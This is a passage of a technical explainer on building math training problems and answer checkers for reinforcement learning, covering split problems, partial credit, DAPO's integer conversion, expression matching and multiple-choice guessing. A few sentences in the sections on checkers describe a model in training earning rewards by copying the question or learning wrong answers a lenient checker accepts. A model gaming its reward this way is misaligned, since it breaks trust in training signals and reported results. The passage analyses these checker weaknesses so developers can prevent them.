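Splitting keeps both parts but can lose context. On its own, part (b) refers to "the line" without identifying it. *FinExam-10K* (2026) documents this problem in a collection of finance exam questions, some of which had been split from a shared case description. A manual check of 30 questions from each of three difficulty levels found missing context in 17 of the 30 hard questions but only 6 of the other 60. A filter that selects problems with low solve rates would therefore tend to collect questions with missing context.

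Part (b) can be repaired by repeating the opening sentence: "The line y = 2x + k is tangent to the parabola y = x². Find the area of the triangle that the line forms with the two axes." The solver then has to find k without help. This is better than inserting the result of part (a), so that part (b) begins with "The line y = 2x − 1". That version gives away the answer to (a), no longer involves tangency, and would carry over any error in the stored value of k.

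A check from *ReverseMath* (2026) could catch both faults. A model receives a problem that is supposed to hide a known value and returns an answer, a verdict that no unique answer exists, or a warning that the text reveals the value. For a split problem, a verdict of no unique answer would point to lost context, and a warning would point to a result given away.

If the last part depends on the earlier ones, a developer can keep only that part and the opening sentence. In this example, that would keep the most interesting question, but the checker would reward a solver who makes a sign error. The error gives k = 1 and the line y = 2x + 1, which also forms a triangle of area 1/4.

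Asking for the ordered pair (k, area) exposes the error in k, since (1, 1/4) does not match (−1, 1/4). The question must state the order, and the checker must be able to parse pairs.

The parts can also be combined into one number, such as the sum of k and the area. The correct sum is −3/4. This catches the sign error, which gives 5/4, but other errors can cancel out. A solver who wrongly finds k = −3 gets an area of 9/4, and the sum is again −3/4. Asking for 10k plus the area is safer, because a solver who does part (b) correctly with a wrong k would get the right total only if k = −39, which is an unlikely mistake.

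### Scoring the parts

Pairs and combined numbers are usually all-or-nothing, so the model needs every part right to earn a reward. Suppose a problem has two independent parts, which a model solves 60% and 50% of the time. Partial credit would instead pay the share of parts solved:

| Parts solved | Probability | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
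| Only (a) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only (b) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With two parts, all-or-nothing scoring still works fairly well. If each attempt has a 70% chance of failing, eight attempts all fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), leaving the model nothing to learn from. If a problem has five independent parts and the model solves each half the time, only one attempt in 32 gets everything right, and eight attempts all fail 78% of the time. With partial credit, eight attempts at that problem would almost never all earn the same reward.

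The parts of a problem are often not independent. In the tangent problem, a wrong k usually makes the area wrong too, so under partial credit one mistake loses marks on both parts. With the same rates of 60% and 50%, the chance of solving both parts could be as high as 50% if the model solves (b) only when it has also solved (a).

Partial credit can also reinforce errors. If two of eight attempts solve one part of a two-part problem and the other six solve nothing, those two each get an advantage of +1.73, which also applies to the part they got wrong. Splitting the problem avoids this because each part has its own attempts and rewards, but the model then has to generate more text.

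Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StructVRM*, tried partial credit at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, on exam problems in science and mathematics that often include images. They trained a checker on more than 200,000 graded examples to give each sub-question a 0 or a 1, and it agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time. The reward is the average of the sub-question scores. If a sub-question has several blanks, its own score is the average over those blanks. Three correct blanks in one sub-question and a wrong answer to another would therefore earn 0.5. (The paper also prints a formula that averages over all the blanks at once, which would give 0.75.)

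The full system scored 79.23 on the company's own science and mathematics test, and 76.66 without the new checker. About four fifths of the gain came from free-form questions, which often combine several sub-questions, so partial credit may well have helped. But the new checker also recognizes equivalent answers that simple rules miss, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

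## Changing the question so that the answer is an integer

Checkers handle integers more reliably than fractions or roots, so some developers use integer conversion, which adds a last step where the solver computes an integer from the original answer. The idea comes from the AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. If an AIME problem naturally leads to 5/3, the solver typically has to write it as m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers (they share no factor above 1), and give m + n, which is 8.

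The checker then only has to test whether two integers are equal, as in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026).

### How DAPO rewrites a problem

*DAPO* collected problems from the web and official competition sites. The answers included numbers, formulas and other expressions, and writing rules to parse them all was difficult. *DAPO* therefore selected and converted problems to create DAPO-Math-17K, a released dataset of about 17,000 problems with integer answers. For example, when an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, *DAPO* used a language model to change the question so that the answer became a + b + c.

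The appendix describes the prompt without printing it in full. The model works through four steps, with examples or detailed guidelines for each:

1. Extract the format of the original answer.
2. Rewrite the problem.
3. Solve the rewritten problem.
4. Give an integer as the final answer.

In the worked example, x and y are real numbers with x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the problem is to find the smallest possible value of x. The stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The model replaces the numbers in this answer with letters other than x and y, which the problem already uses. The new problem gives the form of the original answer as k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and the task is to find k + m + n. The model then takes k = 11, m = 2 and n = 6 from the stored answer and gives 19 as the new answer.

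But the original answer, 11 − 2√6, is wrong. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle with center (11, 8) and radius √72 = 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2, or about 2.5, whereas 11 − 2√6 is about 6.1. A solver who gets this right still happens to arrive at 11 + 6 + 2 = 19, because swapping the 2 and the 6 doesn't change the sum. A solver who makes the same mistake as the original answer also gets 19 and earns the reward.

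The example also shows that the third step may not involve solving the problem. The model only matched letters to the answer it had received, so it could not have detected the error.

### Selecting problems that already have integer answers

Shang and colleagues avoided rewriting by keeping only problems whose answers were already integers. They started with the 17,000 DAPO problems, 93,000 forum problems from OpenMathReasoning and 937 from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematics and programming. They removed a problem if its answer was a statement such as "The limit does not exist", if its answer combined a perimeter with an area, or if another model could not reproduce its answer. This left 42,000 problems.

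Selection keeps the original wording, so it cannot introduce rewriting errors. (Many problems from DAPO-Math-17K are an exception, because they are already conversions.) But it discards a lot of material. *ReDiPPO* (2026) uses the 40,188 integer-answer problems from DeepMath-103K, about 39% of the set. Conversion could make many of the other 63,000 usable.

A developer can also convert problems and still use a flexible checker. *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025), a report on a ByteDance reasoning model, describes changing some mathematics problems so that their answers are integers "whenever possible", and using a language model to check them. This checker was inconsistent even on integers, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting 2¹⁹ as a match for 524288, which is the same number. A second checker, which reasons before it decides, was right on 99.3% of 456 difficult cases, compared with 82.7%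 for the first.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports 98.9% accuracy for an automatic grader of short answers. Checkers this accurate weaken the case for rewriting questions to have integer answers. But a checker that reasons uses a lot of computing power on every attempt, and a model in training may still learn to produce wrong answers that it accepts.

### A recipe for each type of answer

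A good conversion leads every correct solver to the same integer and plausible mistakes to different ones, without much extra arithmetic. The usual recipes are:

| Original answer | Example | What the new question asks for | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 17/96 | m + n, where the answer is m/n in lowest terms | 113 |
| Square root | √936 | the square of the answer | 936 |
| Expression with a root | (1 + 2√2)/3 | a + b + c + d, where the answer is (a + b√d)/c | 8 |
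| Set of solutions | {3, 4} | the sum of all solutions | 7 |
| Function | f(n) = n | f(100) | 100 |
| Polynomial | x² + 3x + 2 | its value at x = 10 | 132 |
| Very large number | 2¹⁰⁰ | the remainder on division by 1000 | 376 |
| Other real number | 9π | the largest integer not above 100 times the answer | 2827 |

Squaring is the cleanest of these changes. If the answer is a length of √936, the question can ask for the square of the length, which is 936, without specifying the form of the answer. A length is positive, so its square determines it.

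For a polynomial, the choice of x matters because different polynomials can have the same value. The value at x = 1 is only the sum of the coefficients, so x² + 3x + 2 and 2x² + 2x + 2 both give 6. At x = 10 they give 132 and 222. If every coefficient is a whole number from 0 to 9, the digits of the value at x = 10 are the coefficients, so no two such polynomials share a value. If the coefficients are whole numbers from −49 to 49, no two polynomials share a value at x = 100.

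When the original answer is a formula in n, the value of n chosen for the rewritten question also needs care. Suppose n points lie on a circle, a line segment joins every pair, and no three segments cross at the same point. For n = 1 to 5, the segments divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹. But six points give 31 regions, not 32. If the question sets n = 5, the wrong formula still gives the correct answer. With n = 12, the correct answer is 562 and the wrong formula gives 2048.

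A larger n also makes it harder to find the answer without the formula. Huang and colleagues found a game problem in two versions, one asking for the maximum number of moves as a formula in n and the other setting n = 40. The answer to the second is 200,293,447, which is too large to find by playing the game out by hand. A solver who has the right formula must still add nine binomial coefficients correctly. The game ends with 2ⁿ in one cell, so if a copying error turned 2⁴⁰ into 240, no sequence of moves could reach the required number.

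Very large answers can make a checker time out, so Shang and colleagues removed Project Euler problems with answers as large as 6.5 × 10²⁷³³⁰⁴⁶⁷. Asking instead for the remainder on division by 1000 would leave at most three digits. This doesn't work for factorials from 15! onward, because they are all divisible by 1000 and give 0. Dividing by a prime such as 997 avoids this for factorials up to 996!, but the arithmetic is harder than reading off the last three digits.

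### Making the form unique

DAPO's example form, (a + √b)/c, does not determine a, b and c. The same number can appear as

(1 + √2)/2 = (2 + √8)/4 = (3 + √18)/6

and a + b + c is then 5, 14 or 27. All three solvers have the right number, but the stored answer can match only one of these sums, so at least two of them would lose their reward for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. Requiring c to be the smallest possible positive integer fixes this, and the answer is always 5.

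Other conditions that sound reasonable can make the question impossible to answer. Suppose b must be squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. Then (1 + √2)/2 still fits the form (a + √b)/c, but (1 + √8)/3 does not, because keeping its value requires c = 3t and b = 8t² for some integer t, and 8t² is always divisible by 4. Requiring a and c to be relatively prime fails for (2 + √2)/4, because reducing 2/4 to 1/2 would make b equal to 1/2, which isn't an integer.

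The form (a + b√d)/c is safer than (a + √b)/c. The question should require that d be squarefree and greater than 1, that c be positive, and that no integer above 1 divide all of a, b and c. Every irrational number of this form then has exactly one representation, which is also how most solvers simplify their answers. A solver who finds (1 + 2√2)/3 can compute a + b + c + d = 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 directly, whereas the form (a + √b)/c would require moving the 2 back under the root to get 1 + 8 + 3 = 12.

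In DAPO's worked example, the rewritten question requires only that k, m and n be integers. The correct answer, 11 − 6√2, also equals 11 − 3√8, 11 − 2√18 and 11 − √72, so k + m + n could be 19, 22, 31 or 84. The ambiguity probably does little harm, since nearly every solver would simplify the root without being told. A missing condition matters more when the requested form differs from the usual simplified one.

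### Different answers that give the same integer

Conversion also discards information, so a wrong answer can produce the right integer. Suppose the rewritten question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a reduced fraction between 0 and 1. Three such fractions, 1/6, 2/5 and 3/4, give 7. In general, for any N greater than 2, exactly φ(N)/2 of these fractions give N, where φ(N) is the number of integers from 1 to N that share no factor greater than 1 with N.

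One problem in DAPO-Math-17K is to find the expected area of the triangle formed by a corner of a unit square and two random points on its perimeter. The answer is 17/96, which is converted to the integer 17 + 96 = 113. There are 56 fractions between 0 and 1 in lowest terms whose numerator and denominator add up to 113, so a model that arrived at any of the 55 wrong ones would also be rewarded.

This problem has 3,042 wrong answers among the reduced fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to 100, and only 43 of them give 113. A wrong fraction chosen at random from this group would match about 1.4% of the time.

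Mistakes that leave the sum unchanged are more worrying, because they are rewarded every time. If the answer is the ratio of one area to another, a solver who inverts it may get 4/3 instead of 3/4, and the sum is 7 either way. Unequal weights would expose this error, since 10m + n is 34 for 3/4 and 43 for 4/3. They would also have exposed the wrong answer in DAPO's example, where 100k + 10m + n is 1162 for 11 − 6√2 and 1126 for 11 − 2√6.

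Adding up the elements of a set has the same weakness, since {1, 4} and {2, 3} both give 5. Zero is a particular problem because it never changes a sum. In another DAPO-Math-17K question, the solver must find the sum of all positive integers x for which 3 × 2ˣ = n² − 1 for some positive integer n. The solutions are 3 and 4, because 24 = 5² − 1 and 48 = 7² − 1, so the answer is 7. A solver who forgets that x must be positive also includes 0, since 3 = 2² − 1, and still gets 7.

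If the solutions are small nonnegative integers, the question can ask for the sum of 2ˣ over all solutions x. No two sets give the same total, because each solution sets a different binary digit of the total. The correct set {3, 4} gives 8 + 16 = 24, while {0, 3, 4} gives 25. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give 18 and 12. Large solutions make the totals unwieldy.

### What "find f(100)" leaves out

Questions that ask for all functions with some property lose the most, because much of the work lies in showing that no other functions exist. For example:

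Find all strictly increasing functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(2) = 2 and f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n.

The function f(n) = n works. To prove that it is the only one, a solver can first show that f maps every power of 2 to itself, so f(64) = 64 and f(128) = 128. Exactly 63 integers lie between 64 and 128. Because f is strictly increasing, it must map them to 63 different integers in the same range, in the same order, so it leaves each of them unchanged. The same argument works between any two consecutive powers of 2.

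If the converted question asks for f(100), the answer is 100. A solver who only checks that f(n) = n works earns the same reward as one who gives the whole proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* notes that, for most models, a correct short answer does not always mean correct reasoning. This kind of conversion makes it easy to miss when the two differ.

When several functions satisfy the conditions, f(100) may have several values. Suppose f is defined on the real numbers and satisfies both f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(xy) = f(x)f(y) for all x and y. The only solutions are f(x) = x and f(x) = 0. If the rewritten question asks for the sum of all possible values of f(100), the answer is 100 + 0 = 100, so a solver who overlooks the zero function still gets it right. Asking for that sum plus 1000 times the number of functions would make the answer 2100 and catch this mistake, but it still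 wouldn't detect a missing proof.

Some function problems lose less when they are changed this way. DAPO-Math-17K includes one that asks for f(2001), where f is a strictly increasing function from the positive integers to the positive integers and f(f(n)) = 3n for all n. The answer is 3816. No simple formula gives f(n) for every n, so a solver has to work out much of the function's structure to find that value.

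### New errors from the extra step

A solver can find the original answer and then make a mistake in the added arithmetic. If this happens in 4% of otherwise correct attempts, the reward has a false-negative rate of 4%, which is still lower than the roughly 14% rate of the rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The rate is probably much lower for m + n, but it could be higher for a sum of nine binomial coefficients.

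An extra step also gives the model more opportunity to change its answer. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced DAPO's training method and saw models reach a correct result, start to double-check it and then replace it with a wrong one. The team did not connect this behavior to integer conversion, so any link is speculative.

The wording of the new question can give away part of the solution. If the question specifies that the answer has the form k − m√n, a solver who gets 5/2 knows they made a mistake. "Find the sum of all solutions" suggests that there is more than one, which may have been the hard part to notice. A developer can weaken this hint by using the same wording for problems with a single solution. Asking for f(100) reveals that the conditions determine this value, whereas the original question left open whether the answer contained an arbitrary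 constant, as in f(x) = cx.

The hint can also be misleading. One DAPO problem asks for the largest constant C such that x² + y² + 1 ≥ C(x + y) for all real x and y. The answer is √2, but the rewritten question gives its form as k√m + n and asks for k + m + n. The intended answer is 3, with n = 0. A solver who has correctly found √2 might doubt it because the form suggests a second term.

Faulty rewrites can be more serious than slips. Zhu and Kang distinguish reward errors caused by wrong reference answers from those caused by the checker. Integer conversion reduces checker errors but risks adding wrong reference answers. This can do more harm than good, because a checker often rejects only some of the correct attempts at a problem, whereas a wrong stored integer causes all of them to be rejected.

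When the stored integer is wrong and no attempt matches it, DAPO's training method discards the whole group, so the error only wastes computing time. The error does more harm when models often reach the same wrong integer, because training then reinforces their mistake. This seems quite likely when the rewriter is a language model, since it may make the same mistakes as the model in training.

### Errors in the DAPO set

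DAPO's developers report that the rewrites were satisfactory in most cases, but they give no error rate. Later studies of the set have examined other issues. Xin included it in an audit of overlap with test problems, and Huang and colleagues traced where its problems came from.

Faults in individual problems are not hard to find. The DAPO paper illustrates the model's reasoning with a problem that asks for the volume of a tetrahedron "in the form k/m" and then for k + m, without requiring lowest terms. The volume is 3/4, so the intended answer is presumably 7, but 6/8 would give 14. Many other problems in the set do require lowest terms.

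In another problem, the solver must construct three points on the sides of a triangle that meet three conditions. The problem contains no question, yet its stored answer is 1. In a third, the solver must find "a necessary and sufficient condition" on n, and the stored answer is also 1, apparently meaning n = 1. Such small answers are also easy to guess. These examples don't show how common the faults are, but they show that an integer answer doesn't guarantee a usable question.

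DAPO-Math-17K works well in training, whatever its error rate. Huang and colleagues removed leaked test problems from five public training sets, including this one, and trained the same models on each. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.3 on seven mathematics tests after training on DAPO-Math-17K, compared with 25.0 to 26.1 after training on the other sets. On MATH-500, whose answers include expressions as well as integers, it scored 77.8, compared with 73.1 to 75.9 for the others. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, DAPO-Math-17K's average of 15.0 was in the middle of the range. The sets also differ in their sources and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show whether converting the answers to integers helped.

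## Keeping one expression as the answer

A developer can also keep a fraction, root or formula as the answer and reword only the question, so that it asks for one expression in a stated form. "Find the area of the pond" becomes "Find the exact area of the pond in square meters, in terms of π", and the reference answer is still 9π. This avoids the errors that integer conversion can introduce when a new answer is computed, but it leaves more work for the checker.

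### What the question has to specify

The rewriting prompt for Big-Math says that a solver should be able to tell what to write in the box. Albalak and colleagues give "Express your answer in centimeters" as a good instruction because it sets a format without revealing the answer. A question about something's "key properties and characteristics" is a bad one because the solver can't know what to write. Several details can lead correct solvers to different expressions:

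| Detail | Reference answer | Also correct | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 2r² | 2R² | "in terms of r" |
| Domain | 3 − x | √(x² − 6x + 9) | "for x < 3, without a root" |
| Simplified form | 3/4 | 6/8 | "as a fraction in lowest terms" |
| Units | 180 | 3 hours | "in minutes, without the unit" |
| Rounding | 9π | 28.27 | "exactly, in terms of π" |
| Order of coordinates | (2, 5) | 5 and 2 | "as an ordered pair (x, y)" |
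| Constant of integration | sin²x + C | −cos²x + C | "with F(0) = 0" |

Variable names are the easiest to fix:

- Before: "The corners of a square lie on a circle. Find the area of the square in terms of the radius."
- After: "The corners of a square lie on a circle of radius r. Find the area of the square in terms of r."

Constants of integration need a larger change:

- Before: "Find the integral of 2 sin x cos x."
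- After: "Find the function F with F′(x) = 2 sin x cos x for all x and F(0) = 0."

The first version has the correct answers sin²x + C and −cos²x + C. These differ by 1, so a checker that tests whether the difference is zero would treat them as different answers. In the second version, sin²x and 1 − cos²x are the same function. A checker can also handle the constant without rewriting the problem. *RLVE* (2025), which describes program-generated training tasks, includes integration problems whose checker differentiates the model's answer, which removes the constant.

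The third pair concerns the order of coordinates. It starts from a worked example in the prompt that Albalak and colleagues used to have a language model solve problems:

- Before: "Solve over the integers: 2ᵃ + 4ᵇ + 8ᶜ = 328."
- After: "Find the ordered triple (a, b, c) of integers with 2ᵃ + 4ᵇ + 8ᶜ = 328 and the largest possible a."

The prompt gives only the solution (8, 3, 1), but (6, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 2) also work. Asking for an ordered triple would have specified the order but still left three correct answers.

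Some format instructions are impossible to follow. Another example in the Big-Math prompts gives a distance in a cube as "10 units", then asks for a volume in cubic meters, rounded to five decimal places. The solver can't convert the volume without knowing what the units are. If they were centimeters, the volume would be about 835 cubic centimeters with the usual labeling of the corners, and rounding would leave only two significant digits, 0.00084 cubic meters.

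Instructions can also give hints. "Answer as a common fraction" reveals that the answer is not a whole number. Attaching the same general instruction to every problem avoids this. *Composition-RL* (2026), which describes combining existing problems into new ones, includes a suitable rule in one of its prompts: keep π and √2 as they are, simplify 6/8 to 3/4, and do not round.

### How a checker compares two expressions

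Even with a stated form, correct solvers will write slightly different things, such as (1 + √2)/2 and 1/2 + √2/2. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a typical checker, which gives the reward if any of three tests succeeds:

1. The two answers become the same text after a program standardizes their formatting.
2. Both answers convert to numbers, and the numbers are equal.
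3. SymPy, a free algebra program, simplifies the difference between them to zero.

The second test can match the two expressions with √2, since both are about 1.2071. Only the third can match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1.

The checker usually receives the two answers but not the question. If the question says that x < 3, then |x − 3| is a correct way to write 3 − x, but a checker without this condition can't establish that they are equal. The question should therefore also rule out roots and absolute values in the answer.

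*CWM* (2025) notes that mathematical expressions have no general normal form, meaning no standard way of writing them that makes all equal expressions identical. Polynomials do have one, because a program can multiply everything out and collect the terms. The reordered products that led Shang and colleagues to accept only integers should therefore be easy to match, so their example shows a weakness in particular checkers more than a limit of the approach. Expressions that mix roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions are harder to match.

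*CWM* presents the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Meta that was also trained on mathematics. Its checker expands the model's answer and the reference answer into two sets of equivalent expressions by standardizing symbols, computing decimal values and simplifying with SymPy. It applies the same steps to the entries of matrices and the ends of intervals. The answers match if the two sets share an expression. The open-source program Math-Verify also compares the answers, and a match from either checker is enough.

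If two such checkers each missed 14% of correct answers and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 2% of correct answers. In practice they probably fail on many of the same unusual expressions, so the gain would be smaller. A wrong answer also earns a reward if either checker accepts it.

### One problem in both forms

One problem in Big-Math asks for the sum

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n+1)!

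and for its limit as n grows. The reference answer is 1, which is only the limit. A solver who boxes a formula for the sum, or both results, could lose the reward.

Each term splits in two, because k/(k+1)! = 1/k! − 1/(k+1)!. Adding the terms cancels everything except the first piece and the last, so the sum is 1 − 1/(n+1)!.

To keep the expression as the answer, one could phrase the question as "For a positive integer n, find the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! as a formula in n, without a summation sign or dots." The reference answer is 1 − 1/(n+1)!. The checker also needs to accept ((n+1)! − 1)/(n+1)! and 1 − 1/((n+1) · n!).

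To get an integer answer, the question could set n = 5 and ask for p + q, where the sum is p/q in lowest terms. The sum is then 719/720, so the answer is 1439.

The first version requires the general formula, but a solver can answer the second by adding 1/2, 1/3, 1/8, 1/30 and 1/144. A solver who finds 1 − 1/n! by mistake will fail both versions, since the integer would then be 119 + 120 = 239. Neither version requires a proof, because a solver can compute 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24 for the first three values of n and guess the pattern.

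### What each form rewards and rejects

An expression carries more information than the sum of its parts, so fewer wrong answers match it. For example, inverting a ratio doesn't change the sum of its numerator and denominator, so an inverted ratio could earn a reward when the answer was that sum, but it no longer does when the answer is the ratio itself.

This is a disadvantage when the reference answer is wrong. In *DAPO*'s worked example, the converted answer, 19, is right even though the original expression is wrong. If that expression were the reference answer, only attempts with the same mistake would earn a reward. Training on the expression would therefore do more harm than training on 19, although a solve rate of zero might alert the developer to the error.

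When the answer is an expression rather than a plain integer, a model can also earn a reward by copying the question. If the question is to expand (x + 1)(x + 2), the answer is x² + 3x + 2, but a checker that uses SymPy would also accept (x + 1)(x + 2), because the difference between the two simplifies to zero. A checker that is better at recognizing equal expressions accepts more of these copied answers.

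For such questions, the checker has to test the form of an answer as well as its value. If it tested only the value, it would accept 561 as a factorization of 561. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) includes prime factorization tasks in which an answer may contain only numbers and multiplication signs. The researchers rewrote powers as repeated products and removed the left side of answers such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" so that the checker would not reject them.

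A checker that compares decimal values can also accept wrong answers. If n is 7 in the worked problem, the sum is 40319/40320. A solver who gives the limit, 1, is off by about one part in 40,000, which is within the tolerance of one of the checkers Xin tested. In the integer version, the correct answer would be 40319 + 40320 = 80,639, while the solver's 1, written as 1/1, would give 2.

A correct solution is more likely to go unrewarded when its answer is an expression. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected as many as 22% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, a difficult training set, compared with an average of 14%. The share was higher for stronger models, because they solved problems with more complicated answers. A checker that is good enough at the start of training may therefore reject too many correct answers later.

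Checkers reject some answers because of how the model presents them. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists cases where a checker reads only the first or last box, or keeps an early value after the model has corrected it. *CWM* avoids the first problem by requiring exactly one box. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* warns that Math-Verify can misjudge problems with multiple answers, which is another reason to ask for a single expression.

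If the question asks for minutes and the model answers "3 hours", rejecting the answer is defensible, but it penalizes a formatting mistake as heavily as a mathematical one. Models may learn a consistent format quickly, as they did when a checker rejected one formatting mark in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. They have less chance to learn if the checker fails only on rare expressions.

### The cost of checking

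Comparing two integers takes almost no computing time. Algebraic simplification takes longer, and running a language model takes longer still. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, which can run Python code and convert units. It was right 91.9% of the time on a difficult checking test and wrote an average of 95 tokens (short pieces of text) per verdict across three tests. Before this training, the model was right 84.1% of the time and wrote about 870 tokens per verdict.

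For five million attempts, roughly the number in the R1-Zero run, these averages amount to 475 million and 4.35 billion tokens. The smaller figure may be acceptable, since each attempt at a hard problem can itself take thousands of tokens. A developer can reduce token use further by sending the language model only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, as Huang and colleagues did.

### What developers chose

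Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ widely. The Code World Model's mathematics set has 278,000 problems, with questions and answers written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. An attempt earns 1 if the checker accepts the answer and −1 otherwise. Before training, the developers removed problems that an earlier version of the model solved in all 32 attempts, both to save computing time and to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that ended in a memorized answer. The finished model scored 76.0% on the 2024 AIME, but its training also included a lot of programming, so the score doesn't show how well the mathematics set worked.

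Other developers kept expressions but limited their length. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) describes filtering problems by the number of characters in the answer, because the checker matched sentence answers exactly, so small differences in wording could cause a rejection. For *T1* (2025), a language model extracted each answer and shortened it as much as possible, which made it easier for another language model to check. After a filter that also removed easy problems, that set had 30,000 problems.

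A flexible checker lets a developer keep more types of answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* audited OpenMathReasoning on the assumption that a language model would check the answers. The audit prompt therefore allowed coordinates, intervals and lists of all solutions, but not reference answers that contained several lines of derivation. In *VeriEvol*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) standardized percentages, units and simple expressions before deciding whether to accept an answer into their set of visual mathematics problems.

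Some papers still use integer answers, including *ReDiPPO*, from July 2026. The cross-domain study combines DAPO's integer problems with two sets that also contain expressions, and checks them all with the same three tests.

### Does either form train better models?

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same problems once with expressions as answers and once with integers. Huang and colleagues come closest in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, which compares five training sets, but those sets also contain different problems. DAPO-Math-17K came first in the combined ranking, ahead of DeepScaleR, DeepMath-103K, Skywork-OR1 and OpenR1. But DeepMath-103K, whose answers are mostly not integers, did better than DAPO-Math-17K with the smaller of the two models.

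In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a better checker produced a gain of 2.3 points on the same problems. Integer answers might produce a similar gain by avoiding the same rejections, but faulty rewrites and wrong answers that happen to give the right integer could offset some of it.

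## What a lucky guess earns in a multiple-choice question

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which is even easier to check than an integer, but a model can pick the right letter without solving the problem. The harm depends on how often this happens and on whether the model is guessing blindly or using information in the options.

### How many rewards are luck

Suppose a model solves a problem with sound reasoning in a share s of its attempts, and otherwise picks one of the n options at random. Sound attempts then make up s of all attempts and lucky guesses make up (1 − s)/n, so the share of rewarded attempts with sound reasoning is

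s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

For example, suppose 8 of 80 attempts at a four-option question have sound reasoning (s = 0.1). Of the other 72, 18 are lucky guesses, so only 8 of the 26 rewarded attempts (31%) have sound reasoning. With ten options, the share is 53%. For an open-ended problem, the chance of guessing the answer replaces 1/n. If that chance is 1%, the share is 92%.

| Sound attempts | Four options | Ten options | Open-ended, guessed 1% of the time |
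|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 99% |

Luck matters most on hard problems, and it makes them look easier than they are. A model that can't solve a four-option question still gets it right about 25% of the time by guessing. Eight attempts at such a question include at least one lucky guess 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so a filter that drops problems with no matching attempts would usually keep it. In the open-ended version, the chance of at least one lucky guess in eight attempts is only 8%.

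A developer can correct the observed solve rate for lucky guesses. If a question has n options and the observed solve rate is r, the share of sound attempts is (nr − 1)/(n − 1), assuming every other attempt is a blind guess. An observed rate of 32.5% on a four-option question therefore corresponds to a true rate of 10%.

### Whether the luck averages out

On a four-option question that the model can't solve, the update reinforces about two lucky attempts in eight, faulty reasoning included, but it also makes the six unlucky ones less likely. With advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the average for a guess is

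1/4 × 1.73 − 3/4 × 0.58 ≈ 0

A single update can therefore reinforce a bad step, but over many problems these effects tend to cancel out.

If some attempts are sound, the average even turns against guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. Their proof assumes a large group of attempts and requires that sound reasoning lead to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If 10% of attempts are sound and always end in the right answer, their formulas give these averages:

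| Chance that an unsound attempt is right | Average advantage of a sound attempt | Average advantage of an unsound attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | +1.44 | −0.16 |
| 10% (ten options) | +2.06 | −0.23 |
| 1% (open-ended) | +2.86 | −0.32 |

So even when 69% of the rewarded attempts are lucky guesses, training makes guessing less likely, because most guesses fail. With four options, though, both averages are about half as large as they are for the open-ended problem.

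*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of how GRPO changes the share of bad solutions over time. Blind guessing among n options gives J = 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four options. Since J stays above zero, luck would slow learning without reversing it. In the paper's experiments on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The mathematical model also implies that if a language model never finds a sound solution to a hard problem, training has no sound solution to reinforce, however many guesses succeed.

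Experiments with wrong reference answers are less consistent on how much noise training can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), noise of up to 30% barely affected test results in most settings, while Zhu and Kang found that even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly. Neither experiment tested lucky guesses, which earn rewards for wrong reasoning but never cause a correct solution to lose its reward.

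### Guessing, elimination and working backward

The effects of luck cancel out only if no type of unsound attempt succeeds more often than the others. With options to look at, some types do. Consider this question:

Which real number x satisfies √(x + 5) + √(x − 3) = 4? (A) −4 (B) 2 (C) 4 (D) 11

To solve it without the options, one can move the second root to the right and square both sides, which gives x + 5 = 16 − 8√(x − 3) + x − 3. This simplifies to √(x − 3) = 1, so x = 4. The options allow three shortcuts:

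- **Guessing:** The solver picks a letter at random and is right 25% of the time.
- **Elimination:** The second root needs x to be at least 3, which rules out −4 and 2. A guess between 4 and 11 is right 50% of the time.
- **Working backward:** The solver tries each option in the equation. Since √9 + √1 = 4, the answer is C, and this method is right every time.

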